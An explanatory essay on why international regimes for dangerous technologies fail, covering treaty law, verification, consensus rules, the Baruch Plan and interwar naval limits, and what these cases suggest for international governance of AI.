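# Why International Agreements on Dangerous Technologies Fail, and What That Means for AI

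## What a technology regime is and how one can fail

An international technology regime is the set of rules, meetings and bodies through which states jointly govern one technology, whether or not a treaty exists. Since the First World War, governments have tried to build such regimes for battleships, atomic energy, missiles, biological weapons, landmines and cyber operations. Some attempts never reached an agreement, while others produced agreements that held for years and then ended. Governments would have to go through much the same steps to set any international limit on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, so people who work on AI governance study the older cases.

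### Regimes, treaties and norms

The standard academic definition comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1982), who described regimes in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* as principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge. He distinguished regimes from agreements, which are often one-off bargains. The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, for instance, includes a treaty, an inspection agency (the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) and a long-standing practice of meetings and reports, and it can outlast any single deal states make within it.

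Krasner also distinguished a weakened regime from one under open challenge. A spy who poses as a diplomat weakens the rules of diplomacy by breaking them, but the principle behind them survives because he hides what he is doing. Iran's government attacked the principle itself when it backed the seizure of American diplomats. The same distinction applies to arms agreements, which secret cheating weakens and public repudiation openly challenges.

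Some scholars doubt that regimes matter. Susan Strange, whose objection Krasner printed alongside his own essay, argued that power and interest determine outcomes and that regimes break down as soon as either shifts. If she was right, careful drafting cannot save an agreement whose parties no longer want it. Krasner conceded that regimes have little effect where each state cares mainly about its lead over the other, and security is closer to that condition than trade is.

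Commitments within a regime differ in legal force. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty between Britain and China, while the 1992 Rio Declaration is a statement of aspirations. An agreement is binding if the parties meant it to create legal rights and duties.

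A political declaration, by contrast, creates no legal duty. A norm is a still looser arrangement, a shared expectation about how states should behave that may have no legal force and no signatures. States sometimes write norms down. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) describes how a UN expert group settled on 11 voluntary norms for states' use of information technology in 2015.

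Governments often prefer non-binding agreements to treaties. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) draws on more than three thousand non-binding US agreements and attributes much of the trend to convenience. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, while a non-binding agreement needs no vote in Congress. Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, whereas Joe Biden's had sent three in total by the end of 2022. Non-binding agreements can still shape behaviour through reputation and reciprocity, which much of international law also relies on instead of courts. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* sets out the case for making an agreement binding. A breach may do more harm to a state's reputation and provoke more retaliation, domestic courts may enforce the terms, and choosing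 the binding form signals commitment.

Legal force is also a poor guide to what an agreement requires. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala points out that an agreement's legal status, the depth of the changes it requires and how it is monitored can vary independently. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspectors. Iran accepted extensive inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal, even though the deal was a non-binding political commitment.

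### From proposal to exit

An agreement usually begins as a proposal from one government or a few. To negotiate on it, states need a mandate, which is a decision that authorises some body to take up the subject and sets what that body may produce. The wording matters because delegates whose mandate is only to discuss a problem can meet for years without a draft treaty to negotiate.

States then adopt a text. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, an international conference does this by a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another procedure. States therefore choose at the start whether to require that nobody object.

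Under most major treaties, a state takes on the treaty's duties only when it ratifies, after obtaining any approval its own law requires. Signing only obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. Negotiators sometimes require that particular states be among them, which gives each of those states another chance to block the treaty.

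Once the treaty is in force, the parties have to check each other's compliance and respond to violations. The United Nations convention has no general rules on checking, so negotiators must write their own for each treaty. It does have a rule on violations, which lets one party to a two-state treaty suspend or end the treaty if the other commits a material breach. This is an odd remedy for arms control, because the injured state's lawful response to a violation is to drop the limits the treaty set.

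*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security arrangements and found that their governing bodies had little power to punish violators. Stronger penalties have to come from elsewhere. The IAEA, for example, can report a violator to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. After investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons, the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban suspended some of Syria's rights, while Russian vetoes blocked stronger measures.

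Exit is the last stage. Parties may leave on the terms written into the treaty. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A government can also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed, but only under narrow conditions.

### Three kinds of failure

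Breakdowns along this path fall into three broad groups. In a failure before agreement, states never settle on a text and the attempt ends, as happened with the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. In a stall, the talks continue without reaching the agreement that many participants want, but they may still succeed. In a collapse after entry into force, the parties lose an agreement that had been working. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned treaties of this kind, on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. It adds Russia's decision in 2023 to suspend the transparency arrangements of New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

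These outcomes need different explanations. To explain why states never agreed, we need to know what each side wanted and what it could not accept. If an agreement collapsed, states had once accepted its terms, so something must have changed: the technology, the balance of power, a government, or what one side knew about the other.

Real cases do not always fit the groups. The United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals, but it never entered into force, so it failed after agreement and before it bound either country. The ban on biological weapons has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme in violation of it, and later talks on adding inspections failed.

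### Checking compliance and what it exposes

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, using methods such as inspections, satellites and exchanges of data. A hygiene inspector verifies that a restaurant's refrigerator is clean by opening it, not by phoning the owner to ask. The verification gap is the difference between what an agreement forbids and what its parties can detect.

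Dual use widens that gap. A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses, much as a kitchen knife can chop onions or wound someone. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, which makes it hard for governments to restrain the weapon without losing the civilian benefit. Dual use also complicates inspection. Inspectors can easily tell a battleship from a ferry, but code for attacking a network may look much like code for testing its defences.

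Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other side's secrets or weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and treat it as the main obstacle to arms control. A householder who lets a hostile neighbour search every room to prove that there is no gun in the house also shows the neighbour which window does not lock.

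Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq in the 1990s. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Outsiders therefore never got the reassurance they wanted, which Coe and Vaynman count among the causes of the 2003 war.

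The trade-off is harsher for some agreements and countries than for others. Inspectors could check a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear bombs by visiting a small number of large plants. They might need access to many military bases, which hold unrelated secrets, to check a ban on turning that material into bombs. A country with a free press and privately owned plants has less to lose from inspections than one where the army owns the factories.

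Some earlier scholars explain such failures mainly by domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman, who also set out their argument as a formal bargaining model, reply that domestic hawks have a case only because the inspections on offer are too weak to satisfy them. This is less convincing for agreements that break down after both sides have accepted inspectors. Russia and the United States inspected each other's nuclear forces under New START for years, and when Russia suspended its participation, President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason.

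### Who can block a decision, and where

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects. InforMEA, a UN-run information service on environmental treaties, says the chair usually asks whether there is consensus and, if nobody formally objects, declares the matter decided. A proposal can therefore pass without enthusiastic support, but a single state can block it.

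A consensus rule gives each state a say over what other states may agree among themselves in that forum. States do not need the rule to avoid unwanted duties, since a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. There is still a reasonable case for it. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), weighs the legitimacy of consensus outcomes against the wish for progress. A text that no major power blocked is also more likely to attract the major powers later.

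A majority that is blocked in one negotiating body can try forum shopping, which means choosing or creating a body whose members and rules favour one's own position. In March 2013, Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers sales of conventional weapons, by objecting to its final text at a conference that required consensus. Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* reports that within days the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. This got the treaty adopted but could not make the objectors join it.

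### Why failures are hard to learn from

There are few cases, and each has several plausible causes. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe study the atomic negotiations of the 1940s for lessons about AI. They warn that the episode is in some respects a single observation. They also judge its failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. American and Soviet expectations were far apart, the two states' interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945, so removing one of these causes might not have changed the outcome.

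A subtler difficulty is that studying only failures can mislead us about their causes. Suppose a historian finds deep distrust between the rivals in each of ten failed negotiations. If the rivals in ten successful negotiations also distrusted each other, distrust cannot explain why some negotiations failed and others did not. This is a practical concern because Cold War arms control was largely between enemies.

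Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles, one that failed and a later one that led to a treaty, and argue that the trade-off over inspections had eased by the second. The rivals and the weapons were the same in both, which rules out many other explanations. But leaders and the wider political climate had also changed, so even this well-matched comparison leaves some doubt.

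Studies that compare several agreements have problems too. Wasil and colleagues conclude from five arrangements that verification is essential, and the contrast between the uninspected biological weapons ban and the inspected nuclear and chemical regimes supports this. But Syria used chemical weapons despite an inspection regime. The evidence that inspectors catch cheating is stronger than the evidence that they keep an agreement from failing.

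Even the classification of agreements as successes or failures can be wrong. A historian writing in 1985 might well have called the biological weapons ban a success, because the first defector to reveal the Soviet programme did not reach Britain until 1989. Agreements that no government thought worth proposing leave almost no record.

Zaidi and Dafoe's answer is to rely less on how an episode ended and more on how the people in it formed beliefs, reacted to news and made choices. They also caution that the results may not carry over to AI, because governments controlled early nuclear technology while private companies lead AI development, and because outsiders can detect a nuclear test far more easily than most work on AI.

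### The cases

The cases that follow vary in both technology and outcome, so that the failures can be compared with more successful efforts. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the clearest example of an effort that failed before states reached an agreement. It also marks a rare moment when influential people in a state with a monopoly on a weapon seriously considered giving it up. Naval and nuclear limits come next because they worked for a time, so we can ask what changed. The Biological Weapons Convention shows what happens to a total ban without inspections. Cyber norms test how far states can get with voluntary rules when the technology is hard to see and rival groups of states prefer different forums.

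The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have stalled the longest and are the case closest to AI. Landmines and cluster munitions are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. In both cases, frustrated governments left a forum that required consensus and wrote their treaties elsewhere, without several of the largest military powers.

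## The Baruch Plan: the attempt to place atomic energy under international control, 1944 to 1949

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under the control of an international agency, after which the United States would give up its atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed giving up the bomb first and setting up international control afterward. The two governments never agreed on a text, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

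### From Bohr to the United Nations

Scientists asked for international control more than a year before the first atomic test. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who knew about the American bomb project, met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating before an arms race began. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, Bohr gave no details of how control would work, including how it would deal with inspection, raw materials or existing weapons. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away wondering whether he was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

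Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior officials in American wartime science, made a more practical case in September 1944. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, after which they thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security. They wanted to share the science with all countries, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections.

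Few other officials gave the subject much thought before August 1945, because few knew the bomb existed. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, first hoped to trade atomic information for political liberalisation inside the Soviet Union. By September 1945 he had dropped that idea and proposed a covenant not to use atomic energy for weapons, with no safeguards or penalties.

Bush supplied the missing structure in November 1945 with a plan in stages. A UN agency would first spread basic scientific information. UN inspectors would then begin work while countries gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department adopted the plan but allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. When Secretary of State James Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow in December, he left out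 key passages on the stages. This upset President Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them. American officials were already arguing about the order of the steps six months before Baruch presented his plan.

At the Moscow meeting, Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly set it up in January 1946 and asked it to propose ways to control atomic energy, eliminate atomic weapons and guard against cheating.

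### An owner instead of an inspector

The American government now needed a proposal. Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and the committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, taught the others the physics and drafted most of the text. The other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They finished in under eight weeks, and their report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

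The consultants had first tried to design an inspection system. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains that they gave up because peaceful and military work involve most of the same steps. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for a bomb. If countries may run such reactors and only promise not to misuse them, inspectors have to work out what the operators intend.

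The practical difficulties were just as discouraging. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant separating bomb-grade uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as gauges. Inspectors who did nothing but inspect would fall behind the science, and would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. Above all, rival countries would suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat.

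Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency called the Atomic Development Authority would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would be illegal for anyone else to open a uranium mine, whatever the purpose. This would make violations easier to identify, because inspectors would not have to judge whether a mine was meant for peaceful or military use.

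This looked feasible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium was useful only in combination with it. The Authority would survey the world's deposits, mine and refine the ore, and run the plants that produced plutonium and uranium-235, the two bomb materials. It would also do its own research on atomic explosives, so that no country could find a shortcut before the Authority knew of it. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as medical research and some power generation. If the Authority suspected a secret site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court and ask for access.

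The consultants also planned for the possibility that a country would seize the Authority's plants on its territory. They did not expect the Authority to defend them, so they proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries. After a seizure, other countries would still have similar facilities. The scheme therefore offered early warning of a bomb programme but no guarantee of stopping one. Baruch later told the UN that a country might build a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

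### The error about denaturing

Part of the scheme relied on a technical hope that did not work out. The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" uranium-235 and plutonium, much as manufacturers make industrial alcohol undrinkable, by mixing in another isotope of the same element (a form with the same chemistry but a different atomic weight). The mixture would still fuel a reactor but would not readily explode. Because ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes, a country would need a large, specialised plant to undo the process.

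Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that a country could remove the additive with enough effort, and that new discoveries might make the mixture usable in a bomb. But newspaper readers got a more optimistic impression, which the government soon had to correct. In a State Department press release of 9 April 1946 (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946), twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, explained that denaturing could not provide safety by itself. They thought a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the country might already have a plant, they advised against counting on even one year. For some materials, the additive would only weaken the explosion.

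Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that denaturing fuel has not worked in practice, and that people could plausibly have foreseen this. The consultants had classed some power reactors as safe enough for national control on the assumption that they would use denatured fuel. Without it, the Authority would have had to run those reactors too or rely on inspectors to watch them, the arrangement the consultants had set out to avoid.

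By the 1950s, controlling the uranium mines was also no longer workable, because uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had believed (Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026). The IAEA, founded in 1957, received the narrower job of regulation and oversight. Even if the two governments had agreed in 1946, they would probably have had to renegotiate within a decade.

### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko proposed

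Truman chose Baruch to represent the United States on the new commission largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals and obtained the power to revise them. He kept the Authority but shifted most mining and refining back towards private industry.

Baruch's largest change concerned punishment, since the consultants had said little about what would happen to a violator. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". Baruch argued that this could not depend on the Security Council, where the great powers held vetoes, because a country might be only months from a bomb and there would be no time for a long debate. He therefore proposed that no state should have a veto over penalties for atomic violations.

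Critics at the time thought Baruch's demand to remove the veto on punishing violators was not worth fighting over. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty and vetoed UN action, the other parties could still respond as they liked, including by going to war. The demand also made Soviet agreement harder to get, because the Soviet Union had few friends in the UN and regarded the veto as its main protection there. Baruch had praised the idea so strongly in public at home that he could not easily drop it.

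The early survey of Soviet uranium, which accounts of the plan often list as a third change, came from the more generous Acheson-Lilienthal report. That report had already called control of raw materials the first job the Authority must undertake. Baruch did insist on a survey, and it would have troubled the Soviet government under either plan.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle compliance and the exchange of information, and the veto would stay.

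In a closed meeting in July, Gromyko had to defend the Soviet enforcement terms. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he denied that the Soviet Union wanted to leave punishment entirely to national governments, and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions too. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. His clarification did little to reassure the Americans, since the Soviet Union could veto sanctions against itself.

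### Who would give up what, and when

Both plans would have left neither country with atomic bombs, but they differed on which country would move first. This is the sequencing problem, the difficulty of ordering a deal's steps so that neither side gives up its advantage first. The table follows the order that Barnard and colleagues outlined, with Baruch's terms for the final step.

| Stage | What the United States gives | What the Soviet Union gives | If the deal collapses here |
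|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UN commission | Some secret theory | Nothing comparable | The United States keeps its bombs and plants |
| Survey and control of raw materials | Control of its ore, and what it knows about finding and processing ore | Access for foreign geologists, and control of its ore | The United States keeps its bombs and plants, and has learned about Soviet uranium |
| Transfer of production | Its plants and industrial know-how | Any plants of its own | Authority plants may stand in both countries, and the United States may still have bombs |
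| End of bomb-making | Its bombs, its bomb factories and their designs | Any bomb programme | Either country could seize local plants and start building |

The United States would have made real concessions in the first stage. Acheson's committee estimated that the early disclosures might take as much as a year off a five-year bomb programme in a well-equipped country. But the United States could stop at any point in the first two stages and still have the only atomic arsenal. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down at any time during the transition. A Soviet reader could conclude from the same promise that a breakdown would leave the Soviet Union at a disadvantage.

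Henry Wallace, describing the Soviet side, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Washington was asking Moscow to show both cards at once, and Washington would then decide "whether we want to continue to play the game".

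A survey of Soviet mines and plants could also have helped American military planners, who in the late 1940s knew so little about the Soviet Union that they had great trouble choosing targets there. Several prominent American generals favoured a preventive attack before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Truman did not adopt the idea, but Soviet officials had reason to worry about what foreign surveyors would learn, and the Soviet government could not take that information back once the surveyors had gone home.

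Gromyko's order of steps shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone had built a working system for finding secret programmes. Soviet scientists could have continued their work in the meantime. The Americans would have kept their knowledge and could have rebuilt their bombs, but only by breaking the treaty, openly or in secret.

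A different schedule might have satisfied both governments if they had exchanged small concessions, each too minor to be worth cheating over. But the concessions were hard to compare, since one side was offering information and the other was offering weapons. They were also hard to value. In January 1946 an American war plan assumed a need for 196 atomic bombs, while at the end of that year the country had about seven. Even Truman did not know how many bombs it had, and revealing the number would itself have been a concession.

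The commission's eventual proposal let the commission itself decide when each stage was complete, and the Soviet Union could usually count on only one other vote out of twelve there. Barnard and colleagues had left the schedule to diplomats, reasoning that it would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan would work. They were right about that distinction, but the schedule was what the two governments most needed to agree on.

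### The vote and the Soviet bomb

Baruch forced a decision on 30 December 1946, when the Atomic Energy Commission voted 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that embodied his main principles. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) lists the ten as the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. UN Security Council records show that the commission sent the council the report by a letter dated 31 December, so Zaidi and Dafoe are mistaken when they at one point place the vote in the council.

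An abstention could not block the report in the commission, but the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Kihss, writing that day for the *New York Herald Tribune*, called the result a triumph for the American plan and described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement. Gromyko now accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. But he still wanted to move immediately to a convention banning the weapons, while the majority wanted the ban inside a larger treaty on control, so they were no closer to agreeing on the sequence.

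The talks continued with little hope. In 1947 Oppenheimer asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from them. The United States later proposed suspending the commission's work, and the Ukrainian delegate attacked the proposal in the UN Security Council as a move to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions. The commission's efforts ended in 1949.

The Soviet bomb test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, had usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years was much closer, as the Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one.

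Groves's mistake came from his belief that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's high-grade uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that they controlled 97% of output. Because he treated the purchases as a state secret, outsiders could not examine his reasoning, and secrecy rules also stifled Bush, Conant and other insiders who disagreed. A simple check on cost might have made him reconsider. The researcher Carl Shulman has calculated that the Soviet economy's annual output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project.

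### Why the plan failed

The structural explanation is that no arrangement could have made both countries feel safe. The United States wanted enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme, while the Soviet government saw that much access as a threat to its survival. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, which the sequencing problem made worse by requiring access early. This explanation is strong because it does not depend on bad faith. Two sincere governments would have faced the same difficulty, though they might have accepted more risk.

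Stalin's aims alone may have been enough to defeat the plan. Historians believe that he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Soviet documents in the collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. There is some room for doubt, because Summerscales writes that the Soviet side was cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report before it rejected Baruch's version. Nobody formally offered Stalin the earlier plan, so historians can only infer how he would have answered.

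American overconfidence helps to explain why Baruch did not bargain harder for a deal. He and his advisers preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected decades of American superiority. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes Baruch's view that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". A more accurate forecast might have made him more flexible, but it might equally have made the bomb seem more valuable, because American officials were also counting on it to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

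Domestic politics also gave Truman reasons to appoint Baruch and accept his tougher terms, though it had no bearing on Stalin's decisions. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946 and reduced public support for cooperation. Scientists, the plan's strongest supporters, spent much of that year fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. In September 1945 surveys, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

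Some historians regard the plan as propaganda, a description that fits the talks of late 1946 better than the plan's origins. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had largely given up on agreement and was negotiating so that the Soviet Union would take the blame for failure. Moscow was doing much the same, and historians doubt that it expected the United States to accept Gromyko's draft. Oppenheimer later described the Baruch Plan as a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. But the consultants who wrote the original scheme seem to have believed in it, and Truman was at first attracted to the idea.

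Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined and doubt that clearer, better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in late 1945, a Soviet Union content with junior status, or leaders far more afraid of an arms race. This seems right, although some causes mattered more than others. Baruch's ego and the mood in Congress account for some of the harsher American terms, but Stalin's resistance to inspection and the dispute over who should move first would probably have defeated milder terms too.

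### The dispute over the nuclear analogy for AI

AI has renewed interest in the episode, and some writers have called for a "Baruch Plan for AI". Summerscales quotes Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, who asks whether AI has reached its own September 1945, when people recognised a threat but did not yet understand its implications. Lewis thinks the history supports building a large international coalition in good faith.

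Atomic energy and AI are similar in several ways. In both cases, many experts and officials saw early that the technology might be transformative, and some feared for humanity's survival. The science is complex and moves quickly, and civilian and military uses overlap. States also compete for the lead, so each has to guess how far ahead or behind it is. Groves's error about uranium is relevant to AI because a government that overestimates its lead in any technology will see less reason to make concessions.

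The differences between atomic energy and AI are at least as important. Zaidi and Dafoe point to the role of private companies, the difficulty of detecting AI work from outside, and the technology's place in the economy. Atomic power had not yet been developed in 1946, and the Authority would have taken over only a few government plants. AI is already in use around the world, so an agency that owned the dangerous part would have to take over working businesses or find a way to separate that part from the rest. AI also has lower barriers to entry.

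Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point like this for AI, which would make a promise to stop at any given level harder to accept. The accident risks of AI can also seem theoretical, whereas diplomats in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

Some differences between 1946 and today may favour an AI agreement. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers knew more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests were less directly opposed. The second judgement is open to dispute, given how much rivalry now surrounds AI.

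The analogy is weakest for institutions, since the Authority depended on uranium ore being scarce and on mines being fairly easy to distinguish from other sites. It is more useful for the bargain between countries. If the leading country in AI asked a rival to open its laboratories before the leader slowed its own work, the rival could raise the same objection Wallace raised in 1946.

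## Naval and nuclear limits that worked and then ended

Rival powers have sometimes limited weapons they depended on and kept to the limits for years, although the atomic talks of the 1940s never produced a treaty. In 1922 the five leading naval powers capped their battleship fleets, and the caps lasted until the end of 1936. From 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed to a series of limits on nuclear missiles and missile defences, the last of which expired in February 2026. Alleged cheating was a major reason for ending only one of the main treaties, the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. The others ended because a government used its right to leave or because they expired without a successor.

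### What the Washington treaty counted

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships in a race that Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, describes as financially unsustainable. In February 1922, they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The ratio among the top three was 5:5:3.

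No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The tonnage totals allowed fifteen ships of the maximum size each for Britain and the United States, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. These totals applied to replacement ships, so Britain could start above its cap with 22 older ships and shrink its fleet as they wore out.

The negotiators also had to agree on how to weigh a ship. They counted everything it would carry in war, including crew and ammunition, but left out fuel and spare boiler water, which avoided penalising navies whose ships had to cross oceans.

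The parties agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, with a few listed exceptions. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to get rid of every capital ship, finished or unfinished, that was not on a list of ships to keep. They had six months to strip these ships of their guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment, and eighteen months to sink them, break them up or, in a few cases, turn them into targets.

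Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because of a second bargain, which limited naval bases in the Pacific. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the American and British governments promised not to turn their Pacific island possessions into naval bases from which to challenge Japan. Japan accepted a similar freeze on its own islands.

The parties told one another the size and building dates of each replacement ship, but nobody had a right to inspect. This was enough for counting battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but it was less reliable for checking weight. Japan and Italy both built cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit for that type while reporting that they complied.

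### How competition moved to cruisers

Under the treaty, a warship other than an aircraft carrier counted as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. A navy could build as many ships as it liked within those limits, and navies soon built cruisers right up to them. By 1930 the United States planned to complete fifteen cruisers of 10,000 tons each. Designers had to save weight to fit large guns and powerful engines within the weight limit. According to Weapons and Warfare, the first two French cruisers of this kind had almost no protection.

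This is an example of displacement, in which competition moves from what an agreement limits to what it leaves unlimited. The governments had not intended to encourage cruisers, but by restricting battleships they made the largest permitted cruiser the obvious ship to build.

The United States, Britain and Japan tried to close the gap with the London Naval Treaty of April 1930. The treaty's text, published by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extends the halt in battleship building to 1936 and sets total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also brings small aircraft carriers under the carrier limits, which had covered only carriers above 10,000 tons. The table combines the main limits from both treaties, in tons.

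| Type of ship | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
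| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

France and Italy did not accept the new totals, so the other three countries added an escape clause. Any of the three could exceed its limits if an outside country's naval building threatened its security, and the other two could then build more in proportion.

The London rules also gave designers a new limit to work around. A cruiser counted as heavy if its guns were larger than 6.1 inches, and the treaty capped the number of heavy cruisers but not of light ones. Japan built four Mogami-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, so they counted as light cruisers. After the limits ended, Japan replaced the guns with 8-inch ones.

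### Japan's lawful exit

Japan had won better terms in 1930 than in 1922. The United States agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, which would have left Japan with about 72% of American heavy-cruiser tonnage for most of the treaty's life. But the Japanese government had come to object to any ratio at all. *No Ratios*, a press report in Papers Past, describes a November 1934 speech in Philadelphia in which Hirosi Saito, Japan's ambassador to the United States, called for parity through a common upper limit for all navies.

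The following month Saito told the State Department that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels" (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). The American government, in a statement reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), preferred equal security to equal armaments. On that view, the United States, with two long coasts, needed a larger fleet than Japan to be equally safe.

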